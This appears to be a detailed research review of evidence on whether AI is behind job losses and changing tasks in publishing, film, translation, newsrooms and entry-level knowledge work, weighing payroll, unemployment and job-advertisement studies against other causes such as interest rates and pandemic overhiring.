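In written publishing, AI probably caused little of the job loss up to 2025, because the industry shrank no faster than before. Under the less plausible baseline, AI could have caused up to 28,000 of the losses. In film and video production, AI could plausibly have caused some of the job losses since February 2024, but these make up less than half of the fall from the 2022 peak. The evidence does not support a single percentage for AI's share of all 200,000 lost jobs, but the timing makes it unlikely that AI caused most of the losses.

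Job losses are hard to attribute to AI partly because causes can work together. Suppose a magazine with ten copy editors would dismiss two if only its advertising revenue fell, none if it only adopted AI, and five if both happened. When both happen, three of the five dismissals would not have occurred without AI, and none of the five would have occurred if revenue had held up. Attributing three dismissals to AI and five to the fall in revenue gives a total of eight, so no calculation can divide the actual five neatly between the two causes.

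AI can also lead to job losses at companies that never use it. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewers to videos by ordinary users, who increasingly make them with AI. He compares this with file-sharing, which lowered the price of recorded music and forced musicians to rely more on concerts for income. A studio that lost viewers this way would attribute its layoffs to social media, even though AI had made the competing videos cheaper to produce.

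Palmedo and colleagues suggest linking job advertisements to employment changes at individual firms or to the careers of individual workers. To separate AI from the other causes, researchers would need several records from each company:

- the number of staff in each occupation, month by month
- the date when each team began using AI, and for which tasks
- the number of articles, books or programmes produced
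- spending on freelancers and on production abroad
- income from advertising, subscriptions and sales

The best test would be for a publisher to give AI editing tools to half of its magazines, ideally chosen at random, a year before the other half. All the magazines would share an owner and an advertising market. AI would be the likely reason if the first group then cut more copy editors while publishing as many pages, but if both groups cut equally, something else would probably be the cause. Researchers would also have to count freelance hours, because a magazine can keep all its staff and still stop hiring outside editors.

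## Whether AI is why employers hire fewer young knowledge workers

Publishing and film employ too few people to show whether AI is closing off entry-level jobs across knowledge work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. They found that employment of young people has fallen well behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. It is less clear how much of this AI has caused, and why graduate unemployment has not jumped as well.

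### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the full-time staff of firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. They divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, and workers into six age groups. The August 2026 revision of their study has six main findings about the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

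- There is no sign of general job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
- Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
- The young workers' shortfall has widened, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.
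- Employers hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but did not lose or dismiss more of them.
- Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work with Claude.
- Base pay has changed much less than employment.

The 19 per cent shortfall is measured against the number of young people who would be working in exposed occupations if both groups of young workers had fared equally well. For every 100 in those occupations in November 2022, there would now be 110. There are actually 89, which is 19 per cent fewer.

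Some of the missing workers may have taken other jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have become junior analysts become sales assistants instead. Exposed occupations then employ 90 young people and less exposed ones 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, although everyone still has a job. Something like this may have happened in the payroll sample, where the less exposed occupations gained about two-thirds as many young workers as the exposed ones lost, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent.

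Employment in this age group can fall quickly without layoffs, because people leave the group when they turn 26. A publisher that keeps all its editorial assistants but stops recruiting new ones will have none under 26 within four years.

The evidence on how people use AI comes from Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation above average, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. In newer records, the difference is about 8 points. The effect shrinks steadily with age, and occupations with more complementary use added slightly more workers over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI is a cause, because higher interest rates would not be expected to particularly affect the jobs that people automate with Claude. But whether a conversation counts as automating depends partly on the product,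 as the example of blog posts in Claude's chat and in Claude Code showed.

The finding on pay doesn't fit a simple explanation based on either replacement or expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both expert and inexpert tasks, which would have opposite effects on wages, or that employers are slow to change salaries. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

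### Whether something else explains the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them, partly because employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as knowledge workers kept their jobs through the early pandemic. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

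The end of the pandemic hiring boom can explain the 13 points, but it explains the 17 points poorly, because the relative position of exposed occupations had returned to its old level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. The gap also remains after excluding technology companies or computer occupations, where much of the overhiring happened. This is also evidence against the explanation that the gap came from a 2022 change in US tax law that made software development more expensive.

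The table shows how much the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other differences between those occupations. The figures are in percentage points and cover workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Differences allowed for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
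|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

#### Interest rates

Allowing for interest rates hardly changes the result. Occupations that depend heavily on them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and is the same for workers of all ages. So it can't show whether higher rates make employers less willing to train beginners, as in the earlier example of the trainee editor.

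Timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation. Rates have stabilised and then fallen, yet the gap has kept widening. Timing also limits how much AI can explain. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's February reply to critics, compares exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm. This removes the effect of anything that changes hiring across a whole firm, and the decline among young workers then becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The economists accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall, which fits the sceptics' point that hiring weakened before ChatGPT's release.

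#### Remote work and education

Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure explains much less of the fall in junior hiring once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, exposure still mattered. Young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work therefore can't be the whole explanation, but its estimated importance differs between the two data sets.

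Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, by half or more, because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from zero in either sample. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are the right ones. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks and lectures, education is the reason these workers are vulnerable, and adjusting for it removes part of AI's effect.

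Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed. Trouble in the graduate job market can't explain that pattern. AI is therefore probably one cause of the decline since 2024, but the payroll data are consistent with either a large effect or a fairly small one.

#### Whether ADP's firms are typical

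Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the survey figure is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at small or new companies outside the sample. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey's answers in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference.

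The sources agree much more closely on white-collar work. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The 19 per cent finding seems sounder for the kinds of companies that employ most knowledge workers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to all young Americans.

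### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If employers have stopped hiring beginners, the effect should be easiest to see in summer, when most graduates start looking for work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

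The rate in 2026 was not unusually high for summer, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, whom official statistics leave out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

Their comparison of summer 2026 with the previous four summers could miss a gradual effect. If AI began to reduce hiring in 2024, two of those earlier summers already include some of the reduction. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group, because AI may be reducing their work too, for example in reception and customer service. *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, has the same problem. It argues that AI is probably not responsible because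 unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees.

Unemployment can stay flat while hiring falls if fewer people lose their jobs. If *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work, the unemployment rate settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*) when both are stable. If *s* is 1 per cent and *f* is 25 per cent, unemployment is 3.8 per cent. If *s* drops to 0.8 per cent and *f* to 20 per cent, unemployment is still 3.8 per cent, but the average search for work lasts five months instead of four. The payroll data show a similar change, with both hiring and departures falling since 2022.

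Graduates can also take jobs they did not study for. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An English graduate who wanted to be an editorial assistant but works in a shop does not count as unemployed. The lower wage is also not recorded as a pay cut for editorial assistants, which may be why the payroll study found so little change in pay.

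#### Evidence that searches are taking longer

Some researchers do find an effect on unemployment when they compare occupations rather than graduates as a whole. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs more often. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes an earlier analysis, published in 2025, in which Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. The effect may therefore have appeared only recently.

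Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, also found that job-finding had slowed. In their *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), the chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories and for people in occupations highly exposed to AI. But less exposed workers account for about half of the total fall since mid-2023, according to their *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026). They conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one. Young graduates' difficulties also have older causes. Graduates began to lose their advantage in finding work around 2000, according to earlier research by Kaymak reported in Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*.

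#### Danish and Yale studies of the whole workforce

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard used data on 25,000 employees in Denmark from 2023 and 2024 to look at which workers had adopted AI tools. Digital Applied (2026) presents it as independent support for Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that AI had caused no detectable rise in unemployment. Adoption is a more direct measure than exposure, but the data end before AI agents were in wide use. A study of people who already have jobs also can't show whether employers have stopped creating new ones.

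The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has repeatedly checked whether AI is changing the occupational mix, meaning each occupation's share of all workers. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that the mix changed about as much in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as it had when personal computers and the internet arrived. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's latest analysis, from 14 October 2026, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that AI was changing the occupational mix.

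The Yale result and the payroll result are compatible because so few workers are under 26. In a group of 1,000 workers like those in the ADP sample, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and about 57 of them were in exposed occupations. By June 2026 that number would have fallen to about 51, compared with 63 if it had kept pace with their peers. A shortfall of 12 workers in 1,000, spread over many occupations, would hardly change the overall mix of occupations.

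### A measure of exposure taken from share prices

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they cannot show which companies are affected. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tried to identify those companies from the stock market:

- They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach hundreds of AI models. It handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.
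- They counted use as agentic when the model ended its response by calling another piece of software, for example to run code or search a database. Such use grew from 8.5 per cent of the total in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.
- For each listed US company, they calculated how strongly its share price moved with weekly growth in agentic use over 26 weeks, after allowing for the market as a whole. This is the company's exposure.
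- They compared exposure with later growth in job advertisements, using 34.8 million advertisements from 1,784 companies.

For each standard deviation of additional exposure, companies' growth in job advertisements was 2.1 per cent lower over the next six months and 3.2 per cent lower over nine. Borri and colleagues also compared companies before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, which made agents considerably more capable. Job advertisements had followed similar trends at more and less exposed companies before the release. Over the following six months, growth was 4.7 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

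Advertisements for senior posts hardly changed, while those for all other posts grew by 4.5 per cent less. This resembles the payroll finding but isn't specific to beginners. Junior posts did not do significantly worse than the rest, and advertisements asking for at most a year's experience did about as badly as those asking for two or more.

A company's share price can move with AI use for reasons unrelated to replacing its workers. For example, investors may expect the company to sell more to AI developers. With only 26 weeks of data, the two could also move together by coincidence. If agentic use happened to jump in weeks when good news about interest rates lifted retailers' shares, retailers would look exposed to AI, and any later cut in their hiring might be due to interest rates instead. Borri and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and allowed for size, profitability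 and other characteristics, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the measure captures real use of AI. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in official filings over the next six months. The average likelihood was 5.5 per cent.

The study adds only modest support for AI as the cause. Advertisements fell about as much in occupations with low exposure scores as in those with high ones. The estimated fall was 2.8 per cent for production and transport jobs and 2.3 per cent for the broad group that includes managers, scientists and writers. If agents were taking over the work, we would expect advertisements for office jobs to fall much more than those for lorry drivers. There is also no clear effect in high technology, where agents are most used, and the companies with the highest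 exposure are in consumer durables.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. Extending that trend to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). The researchers argue that employers never hired the missing workers in the first place. RAISE US has a stake in the subject because it is a nonprofit that helps people train for an economy with AI, with funding from companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

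White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 missing jobs never existed, and the estimate includes them only because the trend line rises. The whole gap would disappear if that line rose two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before. An ageing population or a slowdown in management hiring could have slowed growth that much without AI.

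A projected trend also can't show what caused a shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring as possible causes. The loss of 700,000 jobs is firmer evidence of a problem in white-collar work, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. But that period starts in April 2023, soon after a hiring boom, which makes the decline in office jobs look worse.

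The report's figures on job advertisements are more useful because they compare industries. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

### How much of this covers writers and editors

None of these American studies gives a separate result for writers or editors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly single out software development and customer service. Even the payroll sample of 5 million would include perhaps 1,500 writers and authors, fewer than 150 of them aged 22 to 25, because the United States has only about 48,000 among more than 150 million employees.

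Writing and editing have high exposure scores, so they probably belong to the groups of occupations where young people's employment fell. But an average over hundreds of occupations can hide one that did much better or worse. The most relevant figures are those for professional, information and financial services, since the information sector includes publishers and broadcasters, but software developers, accountants and consultants far outnumber editors in those industries.

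The payroll data exclude freelancers. A graduate who would once have started with small commissions on Upwork can lose that work to AI without any employer hiring fewer people. For young writers, the fall in freelance contracts is more direct evidence of AI's effect than any study of employees.

### Separating AI from the business cycle

A downturn affects companies whether or not they use AI. The most informative comparison would therefore be between junior and senior staff in the same occupation, at companies that adopted AI and similar companies that did not. Suppose hiring at publishers that adopted AI falls by 30 per cent for junior editors and 10 per cent for senior editors, a difference of 20 percentage points. At the other publishers, the falls are 18 and 8 per cent, a difference of 10 points. Higher interest rates and weak advertising could explain the 10-point difference common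 to both groups. The additional 10 points at the publishers that adopted AI would be the estimate of its effect on the hiring of junior editors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make this comparison because ADP hides the identity of its clients, so they compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. This is consistent with AI having an effect, but the states with the most Claude use also have more technology companies and more remote work.

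Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't could also mislead, because adopters may already be growing faster or cutting costs. Employers can also react to AI before they use it. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that most of the AI effects companies described in the Federal Reserve's January 2026 survey of business contacts were still in the future. But one IT services firm had already paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. A study based on adoption dates would count that firm among the companies without AI and underestimate the effect on hiring. Researchers would need to know when managers began planning for AI as well as when they bought it.

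## How tasks and skill requirements are changing inside jobs

Payroll records show how many editors a publisher employs, but not whether their work has changed. A publisher might keep all its editors and have them correct AI drafts instead of commissioning articles. Job advertisements are a better source because employers describe the tasks in them and write new advertisements all the time. O\*NET, the database behind most exposure scores, changes much more slowly. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, point out that O\*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between 2015 and 2026.

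### Exposure measured one advertisement at a time

Wang and colleagues used data from Lightcast, a company that gathers job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites. They drew a random sample of 9.4 million from the 188 million US advertisements that appeared between January 2021 and June 2025, and measured the exposure of each one in four steps:

- A language model listed three to ten tasks that the advertisement described. Its instructions told it not to add tasks that are merely typical of the job title.
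- The model matched each task to a skill. Tasks that need specialised skills count twice as much as those that need only common ones.
- A second language model scored each task 1, 0.5 or 0, using Eloundou and colleagues' test.
- The weighted average of these scores is the advertisement's exposure.

An advertisement for a shop assistant scored 0.07, because the only task AI could speed up was monitoring stock, and that would require extra software. Advertisements for writers and authors averaged 0.78 and those for editors 0.72, which puts both among the ten most exposed occupations.

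Average exposure across all jobs peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. It averaged 0.404 before ChatGPT's release and 0.389 afterwards. This drop is small, about what we would see if every advertisement listed ten equally important tasks and one advertisement in seven replaced a task that AI can speed up with one that it can't.

### Hiring reallocation and job redesign

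Average exposure falls if employers advertise fewer exposed jobs (hiring reallocation) or take exposed tasks out of them (job redesign). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues grouped the advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority, so that junior editors in the information sector, for example, form one group. Let *s* be a group's share of all advertisements at the start, *x* its exposure at the start, and *ds* and *dx* the changes in each. Then:

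change in average exposure = sum of (*ds* × *x*) + sum of (*s* × *dx*) + sum of (*ds* × *dx*)

Suppose half of all advertisements are for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for event organisers, with an exposure of 0.2, so the average exposure is 0.5. Later, copywriters make up only 40 per cent of advertisements, and their exposure has dropped to 0.7 because employers ask for more client interviews and less drafting. Event organisers, whose tasks have not changed, make up the other 60 per cent.

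- Reallocation is (−0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.06.
- Redesign is (0.5 × −0.1) + (0.5 × 0) = −0.05.
- The interaction is (−0.1 × −0.1) + (0.1 × 0) = +0.01.

The total is −0.10, and the average falls to 0.4. The interaction is positive because the redesign applies to fewer advertisements than it would have at the start.

Wang and colleagues compared each quarter with 2021. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, reallocation made up 52 per cent of the total change, redesign 39.5 per cent and the interaction 8.5 per cent. This total adds the sizes of the three parts, ignoring plus and minus signs, so the 52 per cent measures the relative importance of reallocation and not exactly the share of the decline it caused. In the example, the shares would be 50, 42 and 8 per cent, although reallocation and redesign together exceed the actual fall.

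Higher interest rates could explain some of the reallocation, because finance and information companies are sensitive to rates and also have many jobs exposed to AI. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each sector, reallocation shrank but redesign hardly changed, so redesign is harder to attribute to interest rates.

However, an occupation's work can appear to have changed even if no employer has rewritten a job. Chen and colleagues found that core bookkeeping made up 68 per cent of the tasks in the lowest-paid Chinese advertisements for accountants and 49 per cent in well-paid ones. If employers stopped advertising the lowest-paid jobs, the average accountant's job would seem to involve less bookkeeping. Similarly, editing would look less exposed to AI if publishers stopped hiring people who only proofread.

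#### Senior and junior jobs

The balance between the three parts differs by seniority:

| Advertisements | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |

For senior jobs, employers began moving away from AI-exposed work in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something other than generative AI must have started that shift.

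The interaction is largest for junior jobs. Employers advertised more junior jobs in groups where exposure was falling and fewer in groups where it was rising. Redesign alone contributes less in junior jobs than in senior ones, which is surprising if employers are systematically taking drafting and summarising away from beginners. But within the most exposed occupations, exposure fell most in junior advertisements, so beginners in fields such as writing may have seen more redesign than the average suggests.

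The label "intermediate" is misleading because it covers every advertisement without clear wording about seniority. These advertisements make up 87 per cent of the sample and probably include many jobs for beginners.

### Less sign of redesign in China

Chen and colleagues reach a different result using 752.6 million advertisements from China's five leading recruitment platforms. On the three platforms with the most consistent data, average exposure fell by 0.012 between late 2023 and April 2026. When they held each occupation's weight at its late-2023 level, exposure rose by 0.012. The changing mix of occupations therefore lowered the average by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that.

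The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they measure exposure differently and start from different dates, and China has had a property slump. Both find that employers are moving away from exposed occupations, but only the American study finds them removing exposed tasks from the jobs that remain. The evidence for job redesign is therefore weaker than the evidence for reallocation between occupations.

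The Chinese data also show that tasks can outlast the jobs built around them. For each additional 0.1 of exposure, an occupation's share of advertisements fell by about 12 per cent, while a type of task's share of all tasks mentioned fell by about 8 per cent. A company might, for example, stop advertising for copywriters but expect its marketing manager to produce the newsletter. The gap is only a rough guide, because the calculations weight occupations and tasks differently, and individual occupations vary widely around the average.

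### From drafting to checking

Job advertisements list tasks but not how long they take or who gets credit for them. Finding that out requires studies of people at work, and most such studies of editing, translation and news are small.

#### Editors who make AI drafts sound human

Some of this work is removing phrases that sound like AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. Editors can delete such words more quickly than they can find factual errors.

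How much time an editor saves depends on the quality of the draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) describes an experiment with beginners writing audio description, which tells blind viewers what is on screen. Good AI drafts cut their time by more than half, while weaker drafts saved little compared with starting from scratch. Even with good drafts, the beginners could miss subtle errors or stick too closely to the AI's wording, so they may have saved some of that time by checking too little.

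Hazra and colleagues' experiment with scientific abstracts also suggests that experts find more to change. Editors with doctorates made larger changes to AI abstracts than to human ones, while editors with lower degrees did the opposite.

Payment by the piece puts the risk of a bad draft on the editor. In an invented example, a writer who used to earn $100 for an article that took four hours, or $25 an hour, now gets $40 to edit an AI draft. That works out to $40 an hour if the draft is good and takes one hour to revise, but only about $13 an hour if it is poor and takes three. The client saves $60 either way, and the writer needs two and a half times as many commissions to earn the same income.

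Editors seem more reluctant than most workers to hand their work to AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a US survey, found that editing was the only occupation in which most workers wanted human involvement to remain essential. One editor described checking brochures and flyers several times for grammar, consistency and clarity, and preferred not to use AI, though clients may not share that preference, especially for work of this kind.

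#### Translators who correct machine output

Translators were post-editing, or correcting machine output, long before ChatGPT. Professional post-editors in *QE4PE* (2025) said it saved time on repetitive text and kept terminology consistent, but several found it less creative.

Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026). Seven described reading the whole text before translating, to understand its terms and tone. A translator who is given a machine draft still needs to do this reading to judge the draft, but a client who pays only for corrections may not see why the job takes so long. One in-house translator said her employer wanted AI to speed up the work and asked, "couldn't you go so much faster?"

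Another translator worked for a company that sends much of its translation to agencies, which had begun to deliver recognisably AI-generated text. The company could not ask an agency to keep using the same good freelancer, and it saw a language model as at least consistent. Freelancers can therefore lose work to AI even if the best of them translate better, because the client never knows which freelancer it will get.

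Translators who draft with AI are still responsible for the result. A legal translator compared it to boiling something on the stove, because "You can't turn your back to it." She or he and a literary translator, who both had long careers, could refuse jobs that fell below their standards, while others had to use whatever tools their agency or employer chose. Chechelnitsky and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal contacts and give no pay rates, so the interviews show how the work is changing but not how much income translators have lost.

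#### Newsroom staff who set up and check automated text

Before generative AI, news organisations already used software to turn structured data into stories. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists financial reports, sports scores, weather and election results among the sources. Generative AI can also rewrite a reporter's article for different readers, and journalists can set up such automations themselves. In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), 21 journalists worked with two prototypes, one that learned a routine from a demonstration and one that followed a description in words.

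Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026). Most were willing to let AI change an article's length, language or format, but wanted to keep control of its facts and interpretation. One described producing ten short versions of a master article and checking each for accuracy. Another used AI to draft replies to audience complaints. She told it who had written the article and what the reply should include, then corrected the draft and removed phrases that sounded like AI.

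Form and meaning are hard to separate. A radio producer explained that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" suggests that something had been stopping them. A checker has to notice such differences in every version.

Yu and colleagues also had AI models adapt 12 articles for five kinds of reader. The models kept the main idea, but only about 75 per cent of the information that the researchers considered essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by about five percentage points. Without that instruction, someone checking all five versions of an article with four essential points would find about five of the 20 points missing. An omission leaves no false sentence to notice, so the checker has to compare every version with the original.

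The organisation gains more versions and faster publication, but individual staff often take the blame for errors. One journalist told Yu and colleagues that a coworker had lost her position after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. A reporter with no more than five years' experience said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." Another would be sorry to lose the task of adapting articles, which she enjoyed.

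In Autor and Thompson's model, pay should rise if AI takes the simpler tasks and leaves people with checking that requires more expertise. The people interviewed describe having more responsibility, but there is little sign that employers pay them more for it. That may be because many employers treat checking as the easy part of the job, or because pay is slow to change. Interviews with a few dozen people can't show which explanation is right.

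### Which skills advertisements ask for

The consultancy PwC and the software company Adobe have studied what employers now ask for, and both benefit if companies invest in AI. PwC advises companies on AI and their workforces, and in its report it urges them to invest in AI agents. One of its senior advisers leads its work on a British public programme for AI skills. Adobe sells AI tools to designers, photographers and video editors.

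PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) analysed more than a billion job advertisements. Between 2019 and 2023, the mix of skills that employers asked for changed 25 per cent more in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed quarter. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, but the gap has since widened quickly, to 66 per cent by 2024 and 116 per cent by 2025.

PwC also scored how far tasks rely on empathy, presence, judgement, creativity and leadership. Tasks added since 2022 scored 2.5 times as high in the occupations most exposed to AI (0.47) as in the least exposed (0.19). This gap partly reflects the difference between office and manual work. Across all their tasks, exposed jobs already scored roughly 1.8 times as high as jobs with low exposure.

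#### Entry-level jobs that ask for senior skills

PwC reports that in the United States, skills that employers previously sought only in experienced people, such as mentoring and managing stakeholders, made up 52 per cent of newly required skills in the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 7 per cent in the least exposed. Between 2019 and 2025, advertisements for exposed entry-level jobs that had come to require many senior skills grew by 35 per cent, while those for other exposed entry-level jobs fell by 10 per cent. PwC advises young people to develop senior skills quickly.

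The method probably exaggerates the difference in growth. PwC counts a skill as new to an occupation if entry-level advertisements mentioned it no more than five times in 2019 and more than ten times in 2025. Suppose one advertisement in 1,000 mentions mentoring in both years. If an occupation grows from 5,000 advertisements to 11,000, mentions rise from five to 11 and mentoring counts as a new skill, although the share of advertisements asking for it has not changed. An occupation that shrinks is less likely to pass the threshold. Growing jobs will therefore tend to appear to have added senior skills, and this does not show that those skills caused the growth.

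PwC's test of the expertise explanation gave mixed results. PwC used Klein Teeselink and Carey's measure to separate jobs in which AI takes over the simpler tasks from jobs in which it takes over the more expert ones. Between 2021 and 2025, advertised salaries rose faster in the first group (37 per cent) than in the second (26 per cent), as Autor and Thompson's model predicts. But the number of job advertisements also grew faster in the first group, by 39 per cent compared with 17 per cent since 2018, whereas the model predicts fewer workers where the remaining tasks are harder. Growing demand for jobs in the first group could explain the faster growth in both salaries and advertisements.

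#### How often employers ask for AI skills

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) covers US job advertisements for designers, photographers, video editors and similar roles, but not writers. The share that explicitly asked for AI skills rose from 10 per cent in September 2025 to 15 per cent in April 2026. It was 18 per cent among medium-sized and large employers and 8 per cent among small businesses and people working alone.

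Adobe had to change its data source between the two dates, from Indeed and two websites for creative work to the data company Revelio Labs. The rise in mentions of AI skills, and an 8 per cent rise in the number of advertisements, could therefore reflect the change of source rather than a change among employers. In April, 85 per cent of advertisements still named no AI skill, a figure that doesn't depend on the comparison.

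*Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) also reports that mentions of AI skills rose, and mentions of routine tasks such as data entry fell, in 157,552 job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend because the advertisements come from 13 sources, some of which contain only jobs in AI or data analysis. If those sources supply a larger share of the later advertisements, AI skills will seem to spread even if no employer has changed what it asks for.

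### Whether an advertisement shows what people do

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that job advertisements record what employers say they want when they hire, not the work their staff do. For example, an editor who joined a publisher in 2015 may now spend half the week correcting AI drafts, even though the publisher never advertised a job doing that.

Employers also leave skills they take for granted out of job advertisements. In Adobe's survey, 58 per cent of US photography professionals made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting background elements. That is far above the 15 per cent of creative advertisements that asked for AI skills, although the two figures cover different groups. Employers also don't see some AI use. Yu and colleagues interviewed a woman who used her own AI assistant at a public broadcaster because the approved tools didn't meet all her needs.

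Advertisements can exaggerate change too. An employer may ask for AI skills to look modern, or let AI write the advertisement and add duties that nobody has thought about. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI had modified the text of 3 to 4 per cent of LinkedIn job advertisements, and of 10 to 15 per cent for some roles at newer firms. These shares are probably too small to explain the American results. If AI had modified 4 per cent of all advertisements, it would have had to lower each one's exposure score by almost 0.4 to reduce the average by 0.015. But the share has probably risen since, which will make an advertisement's wording a less reliable guide to the job.

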